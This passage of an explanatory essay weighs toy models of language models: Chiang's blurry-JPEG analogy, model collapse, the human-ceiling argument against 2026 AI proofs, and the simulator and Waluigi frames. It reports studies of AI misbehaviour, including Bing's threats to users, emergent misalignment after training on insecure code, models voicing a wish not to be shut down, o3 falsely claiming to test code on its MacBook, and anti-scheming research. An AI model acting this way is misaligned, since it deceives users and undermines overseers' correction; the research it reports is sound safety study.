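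Chiang draws three conclusions from the analogy. The first is that invented facts are compression artefacts, like the room labels. If 99 per cent of the original is gone, he argues, we should expect much of the reconstruction to be made up, and a reader can find the errors only by comparing it with the original. Checking against the original was good advice in 2023 and still is. His account also fits the evidence that models retain famous texts far better than obscure ones, although he went too far in writing that they never reproduce text exactly.

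He left open whether anyone could remove the inventions and keep the harmless rewording. A photocopier can't leave a label blank when the number is unclear, but a model can learn to withhold an uncertain answer. *It's All Training* describes a training text in which a fifth of the factual questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Models trained on it made fewer false statements about people and things, partly because they declined to describe unfamiliar ones.

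Chiang's second conclusion is about arithmetic. A file of a million worked sums shrinks most if the compressor derives the rules of arithmetic and stores a calculator, which can also do sums that were never in the file. Very good compression might therefore require understanding, which is partly why Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Chiang argued that GPT-3 had not got that far, and that its statistical analysis of sums had produced only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. It could add short numbers, but it was right only 10 per cent of the time with five-digit ones, and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1.

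That was a fair description of GPT-3, but he used it to explain why chatbots in general only seem to understand subjects such as economics. The Anthropic researchers who studied rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku also looked at how it adds 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it did this, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. It had learned a real method for adding, though not the one people write down. Chiang's analogy allows for a compressor that works out its own method only in the case of the calculator, which he thought language models had failed to match.

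Third, he expected models trained on the output of other models to get worse with each round, as a JPEG does each time someone resaves it. He predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep model-generated text out of the training data for GPT-4, which was about to appear. If the company did so, he wrote, it would unintentionally confirm that the analogy was useful.

Outsiders can't check this forecast, because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had assembled its data. Even if the forecast had been confirmed, it would have been weak evidence that the weights are a blurred copy. A company might also leave out ChatGPT's text because it was repetitive, or because ChatGPT made more mistakes than textbook writers.

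But Chiang also said what would make him give up the analogy. If models began to write text good enough to train new models, he wrote, "the analogy of lossy compression will no longer be applicable". He suspected this would take a major breakthrough. Few critics of language models have committed themselves this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) of a "neverending shell game", in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds, then say nobody ever doubted it once a model achieves it, and name another. Because Chiang stated his condition in advance, we can compare it with what happened.

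### Copies of copies

Researchers soon found something that looked like Chiang's repeated photocopying. They trained a model, trained a second on the first one's output and a third on the second one's, and saw the quality fall. The effect became known as model collapse, and a 2024 paper on it by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature* attracted wide attention. It seemed that if the web filled up with machine-written text, future models would get worse whatever their makers did.

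The simplest mathematical version uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Draw 100 numbers from the curve and calculate their mean and variance (a measure of spread). Then draw 100 new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, discard the old ones, and repeat. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but the errors compound, which tends to pull the variance down. For example, a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. With 100 numbers per round, the variance typically shrinks by about 1 per cent each time, so after 100 rounds only a little over a third is left. Unusual values become rarer, and eventually all the numbers are nearly the same.

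The outcome depends on throwing the old numbers away. If they are kept, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that, for bell curves and simple straight-line fitting, collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data are kept. Saving a JPEG replaces the old file, but a company assembling a training set this year still has the web pages it collected last year. Training therefore lacks the feature that makes the JPEG degrade, unless the company deletes its archive.

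Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on the subject and found that many of the prominent ones assume this deletion. They also found eight different definitions of "model collapse". Some researchers meant that errors grow without limit, some that they grow at all, and others that rare examples vanish or that false ones appear. In one of Shumailov's experiments, a small language model trained repeatedly on its own output. Its error on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5 to 50 per cent above where it began. This was collapse if the term means that false examples appear, but not if it means that errors keep growing. Schaeffer and colleagues do take one danger seriously, the loss of rare material, because it may hit minority groups hardest.

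The type of machine-written text also matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion weights. The models learned from ordinary web pages, web pages rephrased by another model, "textbooks" that a model had written about a given topic, or mixtures of these. Rephrased text alone worked about as well as the web pages. A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Textbooks alone gave clearly worse results, as did a mixture with two thirds textbooks. A mixture with one third textbooks eventually did better than web pages alone.

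Chiang's analogy does suggest a reason for this difference. A model that rephrases a page takes the facts from that page, while a model that writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords has to supply them from its weights, which is much closer to photocopying a photocopy. *It's All Training* offers another explanation, that the textbooks lacked variety because they all followed a single template. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also covered only one round of copying, and the web pages in the comparison were unfiltered, so part of the benefit from rephrasing may have come from tidying up messy text.

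*It's All Training*, from September 2026, comes close to a direct test of Chiang's condition. In it, researchers from the company PleIAs and several European universities trained models entirely on machine-written text. They started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A leading model wrote examples of questions, answers and reasoning, which were used to train two smaller helper models. The helpers then generated about a hundred questions from each passage and answered them using that passage and a related one. This produced nearly 80 billion tokens in eight languages. Because the text already contained instructions and worked answers, the new models had no separate post-training.

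The researchers compared one of these models, with 600 million weights, to two others that differed only in their training text, which was English Wikipedia for one and educational documents for the other. They then gave these two extra training in answering questions, because otherwise the models couldn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice tests. The model trained on machine-written text still beat them by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open questions. So text that models generated from Wikipedia was better training material than Wikipedia itself, which shouldn't happen if a copy is always worse than its original.

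This meets Chiang's condition, at least for small models. The facts still came from human-written articles, and the leading model's skill at reasoning came from a much larger body of human text. The new models also did badly on tests of broad general knowledge, as one would expect from such a limited set of articles. But Chiang's condition was about whether model output is good enough to train on, and companies evidently think it is, since many recent major models have learned partly from text that other models rephrased. The blurry JPEG is still a useful description of how models misremember facts, but it has failed as a forecast that training on model output must make models worse.

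### From human text to a human ceiling

The safety argument based on this toy model is about ability, and it goes like this:

1. Developers train a language model to reproduce text that people wrote.
2. A copy can't contain anything that its original lacks.
3. So a language model can't do anything that people can't do.
4. The worst dangers require superhuman ability, so language models don't pose them.

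The last step is doubtful even if the third is true. Nobody has ever known everything people have written, so a model that matched a competent specialist in every field would already be unlike any human. Thousands of copies, each working faster than a person, could do harm on a scale that no single specialist could.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the second step in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads "8,633 =" must find the factors to predict what comes next, and for large numbers nobody knows how to do that quickly on an ordinary computer. Scientists who write up an experiment have likewise seen the results, while a model that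 predicts the results section has to work out what happened. The loss would keep falling as a model got better at such predictions, even after it had surpassed the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky's examples refute the idea that training on human text stops rewarding improvement at the human level, but they don't show that any model has passed that level. He wrote that GPT obviously wouldn't learn to factor large numbers from this training. A model that can't factor has to use space in the compressed file to record the primes, and it may always have to. If the ceiling argument claimed only that models trained purely on prediction have so far stayed below the best human experts, his reply wouldn't refute it.

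The second step is also weak because an original can contain pieces that nobody has put together. Chiang described the writing of language models as interpolation, or filling in the gap between two known points, as when ChatGPT describes a sock lost in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. He meant this as a limitation. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. If this was interpolation, it produced a discovery by connecting two fields in a way that specialists had not.

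The first step is also out of date, because developers now train models on reward as well as on human text. The Go program AlphaGo shows the difference this can make. Google DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of skilled human players, then had it play against versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The human games gave it a good start, but the reward depended on who won, not on whether a person would have played the same move. A photocopier has no equivalent of this reward, because nobody adjusts it according to whether the floor plan is correct.

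Reward helps only as far as the scoring can be trusted. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a related procedure in which a model generates data, a verifier rejects the bad examples, and the model trains on the rest. A small program that draws handwritten digits began with 500 real images and then trained on its own drawings for 40 rounds. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly. The verifier added information from outside, and with it the digits became sharper until they looked about as good as those from a program trained on 60,000 real images.

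They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the process eventually settles on the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. A model that starts at 14 will improve until it reaches 10.5, but one that starts at 10.1 will get worse, because it too will move to 10.5. This suggests a more careful version of the ceiling argument, in which the limit comes from whoever or whatever checks the answers, not from the people who wrote the training text, and in mathematics the checker can be almost perfect.

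### The proofs of 2026

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. A model can therefore write a proof in Lean and test whether it is correct without human help. Aaronson observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as of November 2026, no AI result with a Lean certificate had been retracted, while several without one had.

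On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results by its models. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a colour from a fixed list, and every link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links to colour the rest, and starting again with another colour if that fails. The conjecture states that when no colouring obeys every rule, it can be NP-hard to tell whether some colouring obeys nearly all the rules or every colouring breaks nearly all of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*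 (2026) explains more simply that the problem can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI to read it. Some of her complaints fit the picture of a blurry copy fairly well, since the paper cited earlier work that was often irrelevant and dropped names without explaining why the results applied. But the mathematics was correct and original. The proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a device for encoding information that belongs to neither of the two standard families in the field.

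Another result in the same release is even harder to explain as a copy. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if given a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could. Aaronson says most people in the field expected the opposite, so a compressed copy of their writing would have contained that mistaken expectation.

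The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In its simplest form, it is the claim that the number of primes up to n differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of n. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the right statement, and run it through several independent checkers.

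Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had put the date at around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He quotes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right version of the full problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for an easier relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method depends on a kind of repetition that whole numbers don't obviously have. The new proof imitates that repetition with a long chain of operations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

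In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) objects to the idea that AI solved the problem alone. The work took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it without that help. He is right that this proof isn't evidence of what Claude can do unaided.

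Other results are better evidence of that. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In August, after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier batch, Alpöge gave the problems to a public version of Claude with a generic prompt and no internet access. He said that Claude, working on its own, reproduced about half of the results within a day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

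Then on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture is that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. The two proofs gave different lower bounds on the number of steps, so they were different arguments.

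Marcus's objection doesn't save the ceiling argument either. Before November 2026, no human text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians as able as Alpöge had failed to find one without Claude. Whatever Claude contributed, it can't have been a degraded version of an existing proof. Whether a model can do something alone may not matter much for safety, because someone who wants to misuse it can guide it.

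### Refuted, or outside its scope

A defender of the toy model can reply that none of these systems is a compressed internet. Developers trained them with rewards, and the systems could reason at length and use Lean to check their proofs. On this view, the proofs are not evidence against the toy model, because a compressed internet didn't produce them.

This is a reasonable defence of the toy model as a description of base models. No one has shown that a model trained only to predict human text can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps no such model ever will. But the safety argument was meant to reassure people about the systems that companies build and sell, and those have all had the kind of training that the defence excludes. A ceiling that applies only to base models can't rule out superhuman ability in those systems.

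For current systems, the ceiling argument's conclusion is false in mathematics. The theorem about prediction and file size still holds, since it never implied a ceiling. Chiang's account of invented facts is also unaffected, because a model can be superb at finding new proofs and still be unreliable at recalling an obscure person's date of birth.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond mathematics. In comments reported by eWeek, Marcus points out that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice, which cancer research and military strategy lack. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same feature. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI.

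The two agree more than they seem to, since both expect progress to be fastest where a machine can check the answer. The work of Yi and colleagues also supports this expectation. Where human judges supply the feedback, a model may stop improving once its answers are as good as the judges can recognise. That limit is probably higher than what the judges could produce themselves, because recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, but it still depends on human ability.

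Whether a dangerous ability could exceed the human level depends partly on how easily a developer can test it. An attempt to break into a computer is about as easy to test as a proof, because it either works or it doesn't, and a model can make thousands of attempts a day. The design of a new pathogen is much harder to test, because the final check requires living cells and takes days or weeks. Any human ceiling is therefore likely to last longer in biology than in hacking, even though people wrote the training text in both fields.

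## The simulator: the argument that only the characters have goals

The simulator picture is about whose goals appear in a language model's text, while the toy models so far are mostly about what the model can do. The same base model can write a speech for a devoted doctor or for a man selling fake medicine, depending on the opening it is given, and it seems odd to ask which of them the model agrees with. Many people in AI safety came to think this way after reading *Simulators*, an essay that a writer known as janus posted on LessWrong in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

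### Laws of physics for text

Earlier writers had sorted future AI systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one; and agents, which pursue a goal without waiting for commands. Theorists usually pictured an agent as maximising a utility function. janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these. Given a question, it might answer, or it might continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. It could behave like an oracle, a genie or an agent when the text called for one, but it stopped as soon as the text called for something else.

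janus compared the trained network to the laws of physics instead. Those laws determine everything that happens in an exam room, and the people in it have hopes and plans, but the laws don't side with any of them. When a student fails, nobody says that physics hasn't learned the material, because the same laws govern the student at the next desk who passes. On this view, the network is a rule for how a text develops, and the beliefs and goals belong to the characters that the rule produces. The essay calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra.

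janus concluded that training on prediction gives a network no stake in what happens. The network predicts each token of a text that already exists, and the text goes on as before whatever the network predicts. An agent that cared about accurate predictions might try to make people write simpler sentences, but this training never rewards anything of the kind. janus also concluded that a test measures only the character that a particular prompt calls up, so a poor score is weak evidence about what the model could do with a different prompt. That was a useful warning, and researchers kept finding abilities in GPT-3 that earlier prompts had missed.

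The essay was about models trained only on prediction. It left some questions open, including how training on human feedback would change these models.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an academic account of chatbots. They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. When a chatbot says "I've thought of an object," it hasn't picked one, as a person usually would have. It only makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's personality is like the object, in that the conversation narrows down who is speaking but no character was chosen at the start. They note that the effect would disappear if the chatbot wrote the object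 down in a hidden monologue, which today's reasoning models can do.

The same account covers lying. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. To play the part well, the model must lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. Its false statements then depend on what each customer believes, which is characteristic of deception, even if only the character is deceiving anyone.

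### A weighted mix of characters

The simulator picture has a simple mathematical form. If c stands for a character who may be speaking, the probability of the next piece of text is

P(next | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next | c, text)

The sum runs over all the possible characters. Each one makes its own prediction, and P(c | text) is the weight that this prediction gets. When a new sentence s arrives, the weights change by Bayes' rule:

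P(c | text, s) = P(c | text) × P(s | c, text) / P(s | text)

Suppose a story introduces a car dealer who is honest with probability 0.9 and deceitful with probability 0.1. He tells a customer not to bother with the service history. A deceitful dealer would say this with probability 0.2 and an honest one with probability 0.01. Multiplying the initial probability of each type by the probability that it would say this gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the deceitful dealer and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the honest one. The probability that the dealer is deceitful is now 0.02/(0.02 + 0.009), or about 0.69.

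The remark also raises the probability of similar remarks. The mix gave the first one a probability of 2.9 per cent, but it then gives about 14 per cent to another that fits the two dealers in the same way. If the dealer had said anything else, the weight of the deceitful version would have fallen only from 10 to about 8 per cent, so one bad sentence changes that weight much more than one good one.

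This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that a network contains characters, because the same probabilities can be split into a mix in many different ways. In a comment on his own post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) admits that this makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial" unless something singles out the right split. Until somebody finds the characters inside the network, the mix only describes the output.

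The argument about safety goes like this:

1. Training on prediction gives the network no goals of its own.
2. So any goals in its text belong to the characters.
3. Post-training settles which character a chatbot plays.
4. So a chatbot is safe if its character is safe.

The first two steps come from janus. Shanahan and colleagues state them more strongly, writing that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down" and that the simulator has no agency of any kind. But they restrict their account to base models and warn that further training may break down the distinction between simulator and character. The third and fourth steps come mainly from later readers, who applied the idea to ChatGPT and its successors. Nardo added the claim that a helpful character tends to turn into its opposite.

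None of these writers thought the first two steps made a model harmless. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a person tricked into sending money to a real bank account gets no comfort from learning that the program was only playing a part.

### Whether the model simulates anything

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thought the word "simulator" added little to saying that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data. She also tentatively suspected that the word had led to several misunderstandings she had come across. Some people had suggested that a model could reveal what was stored on a computer by simulating a session on it, so nobody would need the model's help to break in. A model asked to do this would more likely write a plausible session with invented contents. For the same reason, a model asked for the result of an experiment nobody has run may give the kind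 of result people would make up.

Barnes had also heard the argument that no training could teach a model to tell whether it was quoting a web page or inventing one, because either way it was simulating someone reading the page. She thought this unlikely because copying words from the input and making them up are different computations. The toy model had led someone to declare a safety problem unsolvable without first looking at the network.

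*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* describes a small test in which the literal reading fails. When asked to review nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters, a model wrote the reviews. A faithful simulation of a truthful person would have admitted to not having heard of the film. Thinking about the training text gave the better prediction, because a film review usually follows the heading of a film review.

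The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises two further objections in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023). The first is that a prediction covers many possible worlds at once. He gave a model the start of a news story about Senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model gave a probability of about 90 per cent that the story came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. But it presumably couldn't tell which of the paper's writers was responsible, so it wasn't simulating any one of them.

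Greenblatt's other objection is that a model can be excellent at predicting text and terrible at generating it. Suppose somebody adds a token to the vocabulary that never occurs in real text. The altered model gives this token a probability of 1 per cent at every step until it appears, and then writes nothing else. On real text, the change raises the loss by only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits per token. But when the model writes 1,000 tokens of its own, the chance that the odd token appears is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996 per cent. The loss on real text would be the same whatever the model did after that token.

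A low loss on other people's text therefore doesn't guarantee normal behaviour when the model continues its own. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from good prediction that a model will stay in character. Greenblatt's practical evidence was weaker. He pointed to the repetitive loops that base models fall into, but he wasn't confident that they were an example of the gap he had described.

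Defenders replied that the critics had taken the physics too literally. They said that the text develops over time, and the network supplies the rule for getting from one state of the text to the next. Nobody had to believe that the network contained a small copy of the Earth. One commenter blamed the essay for the confusion because it used the word "physics" 47 times and made clear only in the first few uses that it was a metaphor. Greenblatt answered that if the state is the whole text, the claim is nearly empty, like calling a language model a Markov chain.

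The defenders' case was stronger on the word's practical value. "Simulator" helps people distinguish the network from the characters it writes, whereas "predictor" leads them to ask whether the model is an agent that wants to predict well. It also gave people an alternative to the parrot picture, since a rule that can produce a competent character must contain some competence. Greenblatt agreed that the essay had probably improved people's thinking on average. The dispute over the word therefore ended up fairly small, and it did not address the factual question of whether networks represent characters and whether those characters control what a chatbot does.

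### The good character that was supposed to turn bad

Nardo's post makes predictions, so it is a better test of the simulator picture than any argument about words. It is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, and stories that introduce a hero usually introduce a villain. Also, although it takes a lot of information to describe a complicated character, it takes very little more to reverse the description.

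He then conjectured that every long conversation ends with the villain. He reasoned that polite sentences never rule out the villain, who may be pretending, but one vicious sentence rules out the polite character for good, because a truly polite character is never vicious. His evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened and insulted users in February 2023. Nardo had seen it turn hostile but had never seen it turn friendly again. He concluded that training on human feedback was an "irreparably inadequate" solution to the alignment problem and probably made a catastrophe more likely.

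Commenters used the theory's own mathematics to refute the conjecture. Suppose a polite character always says A, a hidden villain says A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of one half. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the polite character. After ten As, the villain's weight is 1 in 1,025. In an endless conversation, the chance that a B ever appears is one half, which is the chance that the speaker was a villain from the start.

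Another commenter pointed out that part of the argument still holds because a model's memory is limited. If the memory covers only the last ten remarks, the villain's weight never falls below 1 in 1,025, and a B will eventually appear. If a revealed villain then says B for ever, the conversation can't recover. But the first B may take a very long time to appear, because with a memory of 100 remarks, the chance of a B at each step is about 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰.

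Nardo replied that the surviving villains would be careful ones. A villain who says B only once in 1,000 remarks is much harder to rule out. With a memory of 1,000 remarks, his weight stays at about 27 per cent, and a B turns up after a few thousand remarks. The formula can therefore produce almost any answer, depending on how careful the hidden villains are, which the theory doesn't specify. Nardo conceded in the comments that the change isn't inevitable.

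Experience also counts against him. Models now work through software tasks that take people days, and they don't regularly end up as villains. Christina Lu and colleagues measured how far chatbots drift from their usual character during conversations, and found that the subject mattered more than the length. The models stayed close to that character throughout conversations about coding but drifted away from it in emotional and philosophical ones.

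*thoughts on the waluigi effect* adds that most characters have no single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and a program that answers "plant" to everything has no obvious opposite. It also argues that asking for kindness can't make unkindness much easier to find, because any model trained on human text has already learned what unkindness is.

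Nardo's claim about human feedback also has a gap. He argued that hidden villains would survive training by behaving well during it. A commenter pointed out that they could survive without getting stronger. A villain that never shows itself during training receives no more reward than the honest character it imitates. Nardo did have some supporting evidence. Ethan Perez and colleagues had found that more training on feedback could make models express a stronger wish not to be shut down. But that finding does little to establish whether the wish came from a hidden opposite.

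### Bad code and bad character

The best evidence for the simulator picture is a surprising result from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

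Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain the result with a version of simulator theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a base model learns to portray many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. A person who secretly puts security flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious, so training on such code makes malicious characters more likely, and these characters behave badly on other subjects too. This is the dealer calculation again, except that the evidence changes the model's weights instead of its input.

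The explanation correctly predicts that training on the same code does much less harm when the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security, because a decent person might agree to write it. Researchers now use this effect in a method called inoculation prompting, rewriting training requests so that the unwanted answer is acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

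*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes the good behaviour instilled by earlier post-training, an explanation that needs no characters. It compares base, post-trained and misbehaving versions of one Qwen coding model. Erosion may well play a part, but by itself it doesn't explain why changing the request should protect the model when the code is the same. It explains even less about another case that Marks and colleagues cite, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states. No safety training had been lost in that case. The model's answers fit the nineteenth century, as one would expect if the bird names were evidence about when the speaker lived.

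Researchers have also found traces of characters inside the networks. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in the misbehaving versions. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several networks' activity that separates the helpful Assistant from other characters. It existed before post-training, when it separated human characters such as consultants and coaches from the rest.

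These interventions are better evidence than the mixture formula, because they show that something inside the network corresponds to a type of character and affects what the model writes. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns a network learned from human text may be easier for people to recognise than patterns it learned later, so researchers may be finding mostly the evidence that fits the simulator view.

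The theory also explained the insecure-code result only after the fact. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published had failed to anticipate it. Many of them must have known simulator theory, which had been widely discussed for more than two years. A theory that explains a surprising result afterwards is useful, but people can rely on it for safety only if it helps them predict such results in advance.

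### Machines that imitate fictional machines

In May 2023, Shanahan and colleagues warned that a chatbot with a suitable prompt would play a familiar science fiction character, the AI that attacks people to save itself. They feared that life would imitate art "quite literally" because the training text contains so many such stories.

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and they started its private reasoning for it with words about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that turns everything into paperclips is the standard thought experiment about misaligned AI, and nothing in Claude's training would reward making them. The model had completed a sentence about a secret goal with the best-known example of one. Somebody who thinks of the model as an agent could easily take this for a confession,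 and the simulator picture prevents that mistake.

A single prompted sentence is still weak support for a forecast about behaviour. In research published in 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea properly by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Models behaved worse when they were trained on more text about badly behaved AI, and better with more text about well-behaved AI. In one comparison, adding text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

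The forecast was right that what people write about AI affects how AI behaves, which is the part that matters to developers. It does not show how often a commercial assistant will act like a film villain. The remaining 9 per cent must have had other causes or come from text that was already there.

The same reasoning applies to everyday decisions in post-training. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its hidden instructions confidential. It can train the chatbot to say that it has none, or that it can't discuss them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues expect that rewarding the lie would select a character who is more willing to lie about other things.

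Some habits that models pick up from human text are merely comic. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it tested code on its own MacBook.

### Goals that no character has

Even if the Assistant is a character, checking that character is enough only if nothing else in the system pursues goals. Marks and colleagues say they don't know whether that is true. They describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth" (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

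One of their experiments bears on this choice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads means a harmless question about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, which varied the tasks and the sides of the coin. The base model behind Claude typically gave each side about an even chance.

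A neutral predictor has no reason to expect a coin to land the way the Assistant would like, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's lines. But the result fits several views:

| View | Where the goals are | Is it enough to check the Assistant? | Explanation of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | In the network, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | No | The network has acquired the Assistant's preferences |
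| Story | Partly in the plot that the network expects | No | The network predicts events that suit the Assistant |
| Operating system | Only in the characters | Yes | The Assistant's traits leak into other text |

Other evidence also counts against the shoggoth. When Marks and colleagues typed a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a data file and completed the file. We might expect a creature with its own agenda to show some sign of it outside the chat, but normally there is none.

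Training on reward is the main reason to doubt the operating system view. Networks trained from random weights through reward alone have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. They pursue a win very effectively, with no character from human text involved. So reward can create goal-directed behaviour from nothing, and the first step of the simulator argument doesn't cover a model trained this way. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model already has characters who can pursue goals, and that it is easier for training to adapt one than to build something new. They are unsure whether this will last, and suggest it might not if companies train models for settings far from anything in human text, such as running hundreds of factories directly. They also expect that much more post-training would give other kinds of goals a chance to form. Post-training grew substantially in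 2025, but their impression, which they didn't measure, is that their theory predicted behaviour as well as before.

Some behaviour after training on reward already looks unlike that of any character. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) includes passages of o3's private reasoning that use words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways ordinary English doesn't. Nobody in the training text writes like this. The wording could be a private shorthand that helped the model get answers right, or a harmless by-product of training. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory applies to such reasoning, because a model may treat it as part of its own computation and not as the Assistant's thoughts.

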